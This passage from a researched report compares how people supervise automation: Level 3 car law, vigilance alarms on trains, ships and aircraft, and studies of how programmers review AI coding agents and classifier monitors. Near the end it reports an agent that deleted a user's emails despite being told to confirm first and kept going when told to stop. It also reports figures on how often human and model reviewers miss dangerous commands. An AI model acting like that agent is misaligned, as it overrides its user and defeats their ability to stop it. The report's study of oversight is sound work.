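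The regulation is weakest against failures that the car does not recognise. It requires the system to recognise every situation in which the driver must take over, to check itself continuously, and to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Before approval, the manufacturer must demonstrate this through documents, track tests and driving on public roads. These tests can show that the car handles the situations the testers thought of, but they give less assurance about other situations, and a driver watching a film is unlikely to notice a failure that the car misses.

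### What the driver may do in the meantime

Regulation 157 leaves the driver's duties to national law. In Germany, according to a Deutscher Bundestag research paper, using Level 3 was unlawful or at least legally doubtful until 2016 and 2017, when the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic was amended and sections 1a and 1b were added to the German Road Traffic Act.

Under section 1b, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, drivers may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, so that they can take over when required. They must take over without delay if the system issues a takeover request, or if they recognise, or ought to recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. One example in the explanatory notes to the 2017 amendment is other road users sounding their horns at the car. Under section 1a,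 a person who switches the system on remains the driver in law, even while not steering.

When this law was still a bill, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that it did not define how early a takeover request must come to be timely. Regulation 157 has since partly answered this by setting how long the car must normally wait after the request before it begins to stop, but it does not specify how many seconds a driver may take and still have acted "without delay".

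Japan's amended Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2020, lifts the usual ban on holding a phone or staring at a screen while an approved system is driving, on three conditions. The car must have no defect, the system must be within its permitted operating conditions, and the driver must be able to notice at once if either of these changes and to operate the controls reliably. Honda began leasing the first car approved under the Japanese rules in 2021, in a batch of 100.

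The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the *user-in-charge*, for a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature is driving it. The user-in-charge has immunity from offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They must still be fit to drive, so the immunity does not protect someone who is drunk. The immunity ends when they take control or when the time given in a takeover request runs out, whether or not they have responded.

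The British government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, an older scheme under a 2018 insurance law applies. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that ministers keep a list of vehicles that can drive themselves without anyone needing to monitor them. A car with Regulation 157 approval that covers the UK should qualify, but the agency first reviews whether the manufacturer has shown that the car can follow British traffic rules.

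| | Regulation 157: the car's response | Germany | Japan | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld phone | None | Driver may turn away, but section 1b does not mention phones | Allowed | Banned under the 2022 Highway Code |
| Watching a film on a built-in screen | Suspends it at a takeover request | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sleeping | Warning, then takeover request | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
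| Leaving the seat | Takeover request after one second | Not allowed | Not allowed | Person is no longer a user-in-charge |
| Obvious sign of trouble, but no request | Must itself recognise any need for a takeover | Driver must take over | Driver must be able to notice a defect or a change in operating conditions | No duty to take over |

The evidence only partly supports treating phones differently from built-in screens, as British law does. Simulator studies consistently found that holding something slows a takeover, but a paperback or a sandwich also occupies the hands, and a ban on handheld phones doesn't cover those.

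The last row has more far-reaching consequences. If several drivers sound their horns at a Level 3 car in Germany while its occupant is watching a film, the occupant may have a duty to look up and take over. In the UK, a user-in-charge who keeps watching the film until the car issues a request commits no driving offence.

### Receptiveness without monitoring

The British rule comes from *Automated Vehicles*, a January 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The commissions concluded that a user-in-charge should have to be receptive to a clear and timely takeover request that allows enough time to regain awareness of the situation. The user should not have to respond to anything else.

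One reason for not requiring users to notice trouble without a request was that people are poor at passive monitoring, as the experiments on silent failures confirm. The rule also gives a clear test of whether a car is driving itself. If safety depends on someone noticing what the car has missed, that person is in effect monitoring the car, whatever the manufacturer calls the system. The 2024 Act uses this test in its definition, under which a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately.

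This requires less of the person than SAE's standard, under which a Level 3 driver is expected to feel and respond to a burst tyre. The practical difference may be small, because under Regulation 157 a sudden loss of tyre pressure is one of the severe failures that the car itself can respond to.

One defense of the German rule is that it adds protection without requiring anyone to watch the road. A driver who hears horns or feels the car swerve has been alerted, even if the car issued no alert. But signs of trouble seem more obvious after a crash than before it. A driver who fears that a court will later find a sign obvious has to keep checking for signs, which brings back some of the monitoring that the law excused.

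A narrower duty would apply only to dangers the user has noticed. In their first consultation, in 2018, the Law Commissions suggested a criminal offence for a user-in-charge who knows of a risk of serious injury and fails to take reasonable steps to avert it. The 2024 Act contains no such offence, so a user who watches the car head for a pedestrian and does nothing has immunity for how the car drives, which many people would find hard to accept.

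But such a duty could also do harm. It would give users a reason not to look up, since they could be guilty only of ignoring what they had seen. It might also prompt sudden, badly judged interventions from people who have only just looked up, like those that Gold and colleagues saw even after a warning. Most people who see a collision coming will try to stop it anyway, so the offence would probably prevent few crashes, and the main reason to create it would be to blame those who don't try.

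Another objection is that a user who is receptive enough to hear an alarm may still drive badly for the next half minute. The British scheme requires the vehicle to deal safely with a user who fails to take over, so that the user's response is not the last safeguard. This protection depends on the car's ability to stop safely. In 2020 Thatcham Research, which tests cars for British insurers, objected that the first generation of these systems could not change lanes to avoid debris or leave a closed lane, and might stop in live traffic. The 2023 amendment met part of this objection by requiring systems that operate at higher speeds to be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

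### China's pilots and draft law

China began with pilot programmes. 武 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* that four government bodies announced a programme in late 2023 that made the organisation using the vehicles primarily responsible for accidents during automated driving. It also required insurance of at least 5 million yuan for each Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, one for congested city roads and one for motorways, for trial operation in designated parts of Chongqing and Beijing.

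China's first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. On 25 August 2026, the national legislature began considering a revision of the road traffic safety law that includes a chapter on automated vehicles. Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for traffic violations that a car commits while its automated driving system is active. The ordinary rules for drivers apply when the system is off or the car has only driver assistance.

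Like the British immunity, the draft would relieve a person who has handed over the driving of responsibility for the car's speeding. But responsibility would then depend heavily on when the system deactivates. According to 武, people in the industry worry about systems that switch themselves off just before a crash, which could shift responsibility for the violation back to the driver.

Regulation 157 offers a way to close that gap. When a system approved under it meets a problem, it must keep driving until the driver takes over or the car has stopped, rather than switch off. The data recorder must log each takeover request and deactivation with its cause and a time accurate to one second, so an investigator can check how long before an impact the driver took control.

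### People who supervise driverless vehicles

People who supervise vehicles with no driver have the lightest duty. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving calls such a person the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, lists what the vehicle must be able to do, and the supervisor's duties largely follow from that list.

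Suppose a parked lorry blocks a driverless shuttle's lane, and the shuttle could pass only by crossing a solid line. It may not break the traffic rules without approval, so it stops in as safe a place as possible and switches on its hazard lights. It then sends the technical supervisor a proposed way round and the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve. Even with approval, the shuttle must check the manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

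The supervisor does not have to watch the shuttle continuously. They must assess proposed manoeuvres when the vehicle prompts them to, deactivate it when it signals the need, respond to its fault signals, and contact the passengers once it has stopped. The vehicle must detect its own limits and stop safely if it loses its radio link to the supervisor. The owner must also have the vehicle checked every day before it sets off.

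A supervisor who waits for a signal cannot correct a mistake that the vehicle has not detected. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safer action, so there was no cause for the software to alert a human first.

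California's rules are stricter about contact with the vehicle. The state's 2018 driverless-testing rules require a company to continuously monitor the status of each vehicle and its communication link, and to train its remote operators. A remote operator must hold a suitable driving licence and be able to talk to passengers if something goes wrong. Since July 2026, state law has also required a voice link that lets emergency officials near the vehicle reach a remote human operator. These rules don't require the operator to watch the road through the vehicle's cameras at every moment.

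The word "remote" can refer to very different jobs. A British paper for the UN working group on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four: disabling a vehicle's automation, managing a fleet, giving a vehicle information while it drives itself, and driving it from a distance. Driving from a distance requires constant attention because the remote person is the driver. Germany has allowed it under a separate ordinance since 2025, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

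The same British paper suggests that the UN may need rules for what a vehicle does when the remote support it expects does not come. Such rules would matter most when many vehicles need help at the same time. In the United States, NHTSA is preparing voluntary federal guidance that may include a chapter on remote assistance. The comment period runs until July 2027.

Germany's rules for technical supervisors have had little use so far. In April 2026, no vehicle in the country had a Level 4 operating permit, although trials were running in many cities.

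### The UN's global regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved much broader rules covering both conditional automation and vehicles with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must monitor and report its performance after sale.

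The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries to write into their own law. UN Regulation 185 would let countries recognise each other's approvals, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month. However, a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

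*The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules divide automated features into those that need a "fallback user" to take over on request and those that never do. If a fallback user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

The new rules rely less on fixed numbers than Regulation 157 does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, they put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. This could allow a car to give a driver with a laptop on their knees more time to take over, as Liang and colleagues proposed. It also makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the time allowed is long enough.

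In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with ETSC, proposed amendments that would add detail to the handover rules, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. One would suspend built-in films and games as soon as the handover begins, as Regulation 157 already does. Another would require the car to abandon the handover and move to a safe state if the driver is not "suitably engaged" when the time allowed runs out. A third would redefine "suitably engaged" to require that the driver can physically reach the controls and has responded appropriately, and to let the driver look at the mirrors as well as the road ahead.

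The same group pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a car-initiated handover begins. They propose that an early notice to get ready should not count as the start. Without a clear starting point, two manufacturers could both claim to give drivers 10 seconds even though only one counted the early notice as part of that time.

### Conditional systems on sale

The laws have developed faster than the market. Germany's vehicle authority has approved two Level 3 systems under Regulation 157, one from Mercedes-Benz and one from BMW. Each was an optional extra that cost about €6,000, and both companies have since dropped them from their new models. According to press reports collected by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the reasons were weak demand, the price of the sensors and computers, and the few situations in which drivers could use the systems. GM has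 not yet released its eyes-off system, and the two Chinese models entered the market through restricted trials.

Germany has allowed drivers to look away since 2017, but this has produced little evidence about how well they respond to takeover requests. The registration figures do not show how many cars have a Level 3 system, and neither manufacturer has published how many it sold. Without those numbers and a count of missed takeover requests, nobody outside the companies can check whether the results from driving simulators hold on the road.

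## Watchkeeping rules on trains, ships and aircraft

Few people have driven a Level 3 car, but train drivers, ships' officers and airline pilots have long done jobs in which little may happen for hours. Regulators have rules to keep them attentive. Most of these rules limit how long a person can go without responding before a machine or another person steps in, but they don't excuse anyone from watching.

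### Trains: respond or the brakes come on

On early one-person trains, the driver had to hold down a "dead man's" handle to keep the train moving. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) points out that a dead body or any heavy object could hold it down too. Many railways now use a vigilance device, which requires the driver to do something at regular intervals.

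In the United States, where the device is called an alerter, rule 49 CFR 229.140 covers most locomotives that travel faster than 25 mph. According to the text on FindLaw, the alerter must sound an alarm if the driver has done nothing for a set time:

interval in seconds = 2400 / track speed in mph

The alerter's interval is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph, give or take 10 seconds. At either speed the train covers two-thirds of a mile in that time, so the formula in effect limits distance rather than time. The EU's distraction limit for car drivers, by contrast, does not get stricter above 50 km/h. On newer locomotives, a light must come on at least five seconds before the alarm. If the driver still doesn't respond, the alerter applies the brakes.

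The driver can reset the alerter by pressing a button, moving the throttle or brakes, or sounding the horn or bell. Letting operation of the controls reset the alerter spares a busy driver needless alarms, but it also contributed to a collision between two freight trains at Hoxie, Arkansas, in 2014 that killed two people. The crew of one train had switched on a horn that repeated its signal automatically, and each repetition reset the alerter (Insurance Journal, *NTSB*, 2016). NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* concludes that both crew members had fallen asleep. The US rail regulator later issued enforcement guidance requiring a manual reset (Herrmann, *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01*, 2018).

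### Pressing the button while barely awake

Even a manual reset does not prove that the driver is alert. Peter and colleagues studied the German device, a pedal that the driver holds down and must briefly release at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't release it, a light comes on after 30 seconds, a horn sounds after 32.5, and the train brakes after 35. In interviews with about 50 drivers, some described drivers who snored or let their heads drop but kept working the pedal.

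The researchers then put people in a dark, silent chamber, with their eyes closed and the pedal as their only task, and recorded their brain activity. One participant showed signs of light sleep but still released the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and never received a warning. The recordings suggest that the participant's brain became briefly more alert around each release and then returned to light sleep. Peter and colleagues published sample recordings rather than counts, and the chamber was duller than any driver's cab, so the experiment shows that people can do this but not how often drivers do.

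A collision near Port Hedland, Western Australia, in March 2024 shows the same problem at work. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, in ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024), a driver with more than 30 years' experience was queuing at night to unload iron ore. The driver had been sleeping badly, with the lights on, for fear of spiders after two bites. When the train ahead moved up, the driver set off after it and then did nothing but acknowledge alarms:

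| Time before impact | Distance to the train ahead | Time on the vigilance timer when the driver responded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 min 14 s | 543 m | 80 s |
| 2 min 53 s | 472 m | 78 s |
| 1 min 34 s | 304 m | 79 s |
| 14 s | 47 m | 80 s |

The device showed a light at 70 seconds, sounded a tone at 75 and would have applied the emergency brakes at 90. It failed because the driver was just awake enough to press a button. The driver remembered none of the four alarms and thought they must have had a microsleep. If the driver had slept through any of the first three alarms, the brakes would have come on with more than 250 metres to spare.

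In an earlier collision, at Jumperkine in 2019, a driver passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours, then passed a yellow signal and a red one without slowing. The train ran into a stationary grain train, and the driver was killed. ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024) attributes the driver's failure to slow to fatigue. The vigilance device worked as designed, and the driver responded to it in time throughout the journey. At the start, the driver usually responded to the light, but in the last 35 minutes mostly waited for the tone.

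Drivers had also waited for the tone at Port Hedland and before another train passed a red signal in August 2019. Response time, which the locomotives already record, may therefore be a better sign of alertness than whether the driver responds at all. However, investigators examined these three journeys because something had gone wrong. Alert drivers may often wait for the tone too, and if so, a device that reacted to slow responses would raise many false alarms.

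After Port Hedland, the operator, BHP, proposed other ways to make the response less automatic: random intervals between alerts and a requirement to vary the controls used for successive resets. Random intervals would stop drivers from pressing the button in a fixed rhythm before any alert appears. An Australian regulator has objected that random intervals might not help much, because drivers also respond automatically to the alert itself, much as people click through permission requests on a computer. The ATSB knows of no study comparing fixed and random intervals.

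NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991) concerns a crash at Sugar Valley, Georgia, that killed three people. The NTSB concluded that the engineer could have cancelled the alerter by reflex while asleep, and recommended research into alerters that require a "cognitive" response, meaning one the driver has to think about. More than 30 years later, a single button press was still enough at Port Hedland. However, a more demanding task could distract a driver who is watching the track properly. The NTSB noted that crews had often tampered with older alerters because the devices were intrusive or got in the way of driving.

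Vigilance devices are also best at catching drivers who are incapacitated or asleep, who account for only 4% of cases in which British trains passed a red signal, according to figures cited by Mok. Lapses of alertness or attention account for another 49%. A system that brakes when the train is about to pass a red signal works whatever state the driver is in, and the NTSB concluded that such a system would have prevented the Hoxie collision.

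### Ships: call someone else

A ship's officer usually has more time to react than a train driver, so the alarm that detects inattention is slower. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, set out how the alarm should work in its *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002). The ship's master chooses an interval of between 3 and 12 minutes. If nobody resets the alarm in that time, a light flashes on the bridge. After 15 seconds an alarm sounds there, and after another 15 it sounds where the master or a back-up officer is, loudly enough to wake them. If they don't respond, it alerts other crew members, usually 90 seconds later.

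The officer can reset the alarm with one action, but only from a place on the bridge with a proper view, so the officer is at least where they could see a hazard. Unlike a vigilance device on a train, the alarm never stops the ship. It depends on a second person who is close enough to reach the bridge and has time to understand the situation.

At 16 knots, a ship travels 3.2 nautical miles in 12 minutes, so the longest interval is safe only where dangers develop slowly. The container ship Solong was travelling at about that speed when it hit an anchored tanker in the North Sea in March 2025, leaving one man missing and presumed dead. The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility* gives the visibility as between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. At 16 knots, Solong would have covered 2 nautical miles in seven and a half minutes and 0.25 nautical miles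 in less than a minute. Radar can show a ship from much further away, but only if someone is watching the display.

The master of the ship *Solong* had been alone on watch for nearly three hours before the collision, with the bridge watch alarm switched off. *Waking up to the BNWAS* (Pletschke, 2026) reports that his explanation in court was "I trusted myself." The alarm would have called for help if he had stopped responding to it. If he was awake and had misjudged the situation, he could have kept resetting it until the collision.

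The case for the watch alarm is clearer on the Kairit, a cargo ship carrying wheat from Germany to England in October 2024. According to the *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit (MSIU), the chief officer fell asleep on the bridge after sending a seaman off on a routine safety check. When the master arrived at 6:50 a.m., alarms were ringing, the officer was still asleep and the ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course, heading towards the Danish coast. The watch alarm was off. If it had been on, it would have called the master within 12.5 minutes of the officer's last reset, even at its longest setting. The officer's failure to wake to the alarms on the bridge is a good reason to have an alarm that also sounds elsewhere.

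Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch has repeatedly found similar failures. Its *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) counts 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents since rules first required the alarm in 2009. In 20 of them, an officer had been alone on watch in the dark or in poor visibility, the crew had disabled the alarm, or both. As with car crashes, the count doesn't show how much these lapses raised the risk.

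Under the IMO standard, only the master should be able to change the alarm's settings, but MAIB found crews keeping the key or code on the bridge. Many saw the alarm as a nuisance, especially older systems that an officer has to reset by hand. MAIB favours systems that reset themselves when the officer moves or uses other equipment. These interrupt the officer less, but they need careful design to avoid the Hoxie problem, in which a machine's activity was mistaken for a person's.

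An alarm that reaches only the person on watch has the same weakness as a vigilance device. When the Lysblink Seaways ran aground in Scotland, its watch alarm was off, but a radar alarm was sounding every six minutes. The officer on watch, who had drunk half a litre of rum, kept resetting the radar alarm, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Yo ho ho and half a bottle of rum*.

### Aircraft: vary the duty with the phase of flight

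Airlines have gone furthest in matching the attention required of crews to the stage of the journey. In 1974, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed while approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, after its pilots chatted about used cars and politics during the descent. In 1981, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted 14 CFR 121.542, which pilots call the sterile cockpit rule. During taxiing, take-off, landing and other flight below 10,000 feet, except cruise, airline crews may do only what safe operation requires. They may not, for example, eat meals or hold non-essential conversations.

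Pilots may eat and chat while cruising at higher altitudes, where the autopilot is usually flying, other aircraft are normally far away, and most problems leave time to react. But in October 2009, the two pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 became absorbed in their laptops while discussing a new scheduling system. They missed radio calls for more than an hour and flew over 100 miles past Minneapolis, their destination. They noticed only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land.

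Congress responded in 2012 by banning pilots from using laptops and phones for personal purposes at the controls, and the FAA added the ban to its rules in 2014. The ban applies even in cruise, when pilots are allowed to eat. Eating also occupies the hands, but a laptop can absorb a person so completely that they miss a call.

European rules let a pilot sleep in the seat, a practice called controlled rest. European guidance allows one pilot at a time to rest for up to 45 minutes during a quiet part of the cruise, which should limit actual sleep to about 30 minutes and avoid deep sleep. The pilot then has 20 minutes to recover before taking control again. The airline must have a way to ensure the other pilot stays awake, such as regular calls from the cabin crew. The FAA does not allow US airline pilots to take controlled rest.

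The best-known evidence for controlled rest comes from a NASA study published in 1994, in which some pilots on three-person crews had a planned 40-minute rest during long flights across the Pacific. They slept for 26 minutes on average and later showed fewer signs of sleepiness than pilots who had no rest period. Controlled rest depends on another pilot staying alert. On a Batik Air flight in Indonesia in January 2024, the captain slept with the agreement of the first officer, who then fell asleep too. Both were asleep for about 28 minutes, and the aircraft drifted off course before the captain woke.

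Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests elsewhere on board. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, such flights could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The risks it identified included a lone pilot becoming drowsy or incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a resting pilot called back in an emergency. The study did not show that single-pilot cruise is dangerous, but it put the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot from the controls.

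### Which safeguards a car can copy

| | Trains | Ships | Airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the duty vary by phase? | Little while the train is moving | A dedicated lookout is required in the dark | Strict at low altitude, looser in cruise |
| Second person | Often none | On board, and called by the alarm | In the cockpit |
| Longest interval without a response | Usually one to two minutes or less | 3 to 12 minutes, set by the master | No general limit |
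| If nobody responds | The train brakes | The alarm calls more people | The autopilot keeps flying |

Varying the duty by phase of flight works for pilots because they know well in advance when the descent will begin. UN Regulation 157 does something similar for Level 3 cars by restricting them to certain roads and conditions. But motorway driving has no phase equivalent to high-altitude cruise, because a stationary lorry can appear at any point.

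A second person helps only if the same cause doesn't disable both. At Hoxie, both crew members were asleep, and on flight 188 the same conversation absorbed both pilots. At Sugar Valley, the train had a crew of four, and none of the other three stopped it. Someone further away is less likely to be tired or distracted for the same reason but may respond too late. At Jumperkine, an alarm alerted a network controller that the train had passed a red signal. The controller probably took about 42 seconds to call the driver, and the call came five seconds before the collision. On a ship there is often time for the master to reach the bridge, but a car on a motorway needs a faster response.

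The intervals don't carry over to cars either. At 120 km/h, a 40-second interval would let a driver travel 1.3 km without responding. Railways can use such an interval because signals normally keep other trains off the track ahead, and Port Hedland shows the risk when drivers must keep their distance by eye. Controlled rest is even less suitable. A pilot gets 20 minutes to recover from a nap, whereas a Level 3 driver normally gets 10 seconds to take over before the car may begin to stop.

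Professional crews also have training, medical checks, limits on working hours, and employers who can examine records of their work. A private driver has usually passed a licence test, perhaps decades ago, and nobody checks how they slept. The crews' safeguards did not prevent the accidents described here, so an alert that requires only a simple response is unlikely to do better with ordinary drivers.

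The automatic stop is the safeguard that transfers best to cars, which can improve on it. The Port Hedland train would have braked only if its driver had stopped responding, because it could not detect the train ahead. A Level 3 car, unlike the Fords that crashed, must brake for a stationary vehicle whether or not the driver responds.

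## How well people review the actions of AI agents

Unlike a car on a motorway, an AI agent can usually stop and wait without harming anyone. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads files, edits code and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. The programmer can approve or refuse each action before it happens, review the agent's plan before the work starts, or inspect the finished code.

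While the agent waits for approval, the programmer has unlimited time to decide. The programmer knows to pay attention when the request appears, and can refuse it with one click. The only hard part is understanding what the agent is about to do.

If the agent doesn't pause for review, the time an overseer has to catch a mistake depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can reverse a bad edit days later, but they cannot take back a password that the agent has published. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

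Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the code it produces. Inspecting the finished code therefore doesn't protect against these actions, and someone has to stop the irreversible ones before they happen.

### Approving one command at a time

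The largest test of how well people review the actions of AI agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

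The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated classifier, a language model that checks actions before they run, and it blocked 89% of them. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
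| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue and much steeper than the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's clock test. Some of it may instead come from testers who hurried throughout and so saw more requests. Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have arrived with a habit of approving, or seen no reason to read the requests closely.

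The programmers had little reason to be careful, because the code was not theirs and a mistake would not have hurt them. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and benefits if customers let agents run longer. Even if programmers caught dangerous commands four times as often in their own projects, though, they would still miss nearly half of them.

The classifier's 89% may also overstate its performance, because the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

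### What users do on their own projects

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. This rate alone does not show that they are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. They can compare a plan with what they wanted the agent to do. However, they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step.

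*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 failure reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the request did not give the user enough information. Even a single command can be hard to judge. The paper gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The danger can also depend on context, since uploading code is routine when it goes to the team's private store but leaks the code when the store is public.

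People never review many of the actions that agents take. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works for a bad edit, but it is too late if the agent has already run an irreversible command.

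Programmers' accounts of their own reviewing are more favourable than the results of the tester study. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, which is sensible if they can recognise such requests. One programmer complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

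Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its other actions closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could be due to chance.

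Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The data are volunteers' self-reports, so they cannot show that awareness causes carelessness, but they give little support to the hope that warning people will be enough to make them review carefully.

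### When deciding is the only task

People review an agent's actions better when they have nothing else to do. Yan asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
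|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model screens actions and refers some to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User sets standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Even the lowest of these rates is nearly three times that of Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language, saw at most 18 requests and weren't also trying to write code. People in the flight simulation described earlier also caught the automation's failures reliably when watching for them was their only task. Yan's study and Anthropic's also measured different things, because an unrequested action can be welcome. For example, most of Yan's participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

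The standing rules did badly because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while people who reviewed every action individually approved 40%. Some of this gap may be due to differences between the participants, because Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the random assignment.

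The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user and let eight harmless ones through without asking. Although people had far fewer decisions to make, they blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Asking people to approve fewer actions may do little to improve their judgement in a short session, even if it helps over a long one.

### Reviewing finished code

Programmers also check the agent's work after it is done. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a *silent defect*, which the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

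Participants found and fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had turned out. In 79% of the failures, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, whereas testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. Across the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, checking ended at different points:

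| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six failures came from not checking beyond the minimum. Five participants saw the evidence but misread it, like the drivers at the Volvo test track who saw the obstacle and hit it anyway. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

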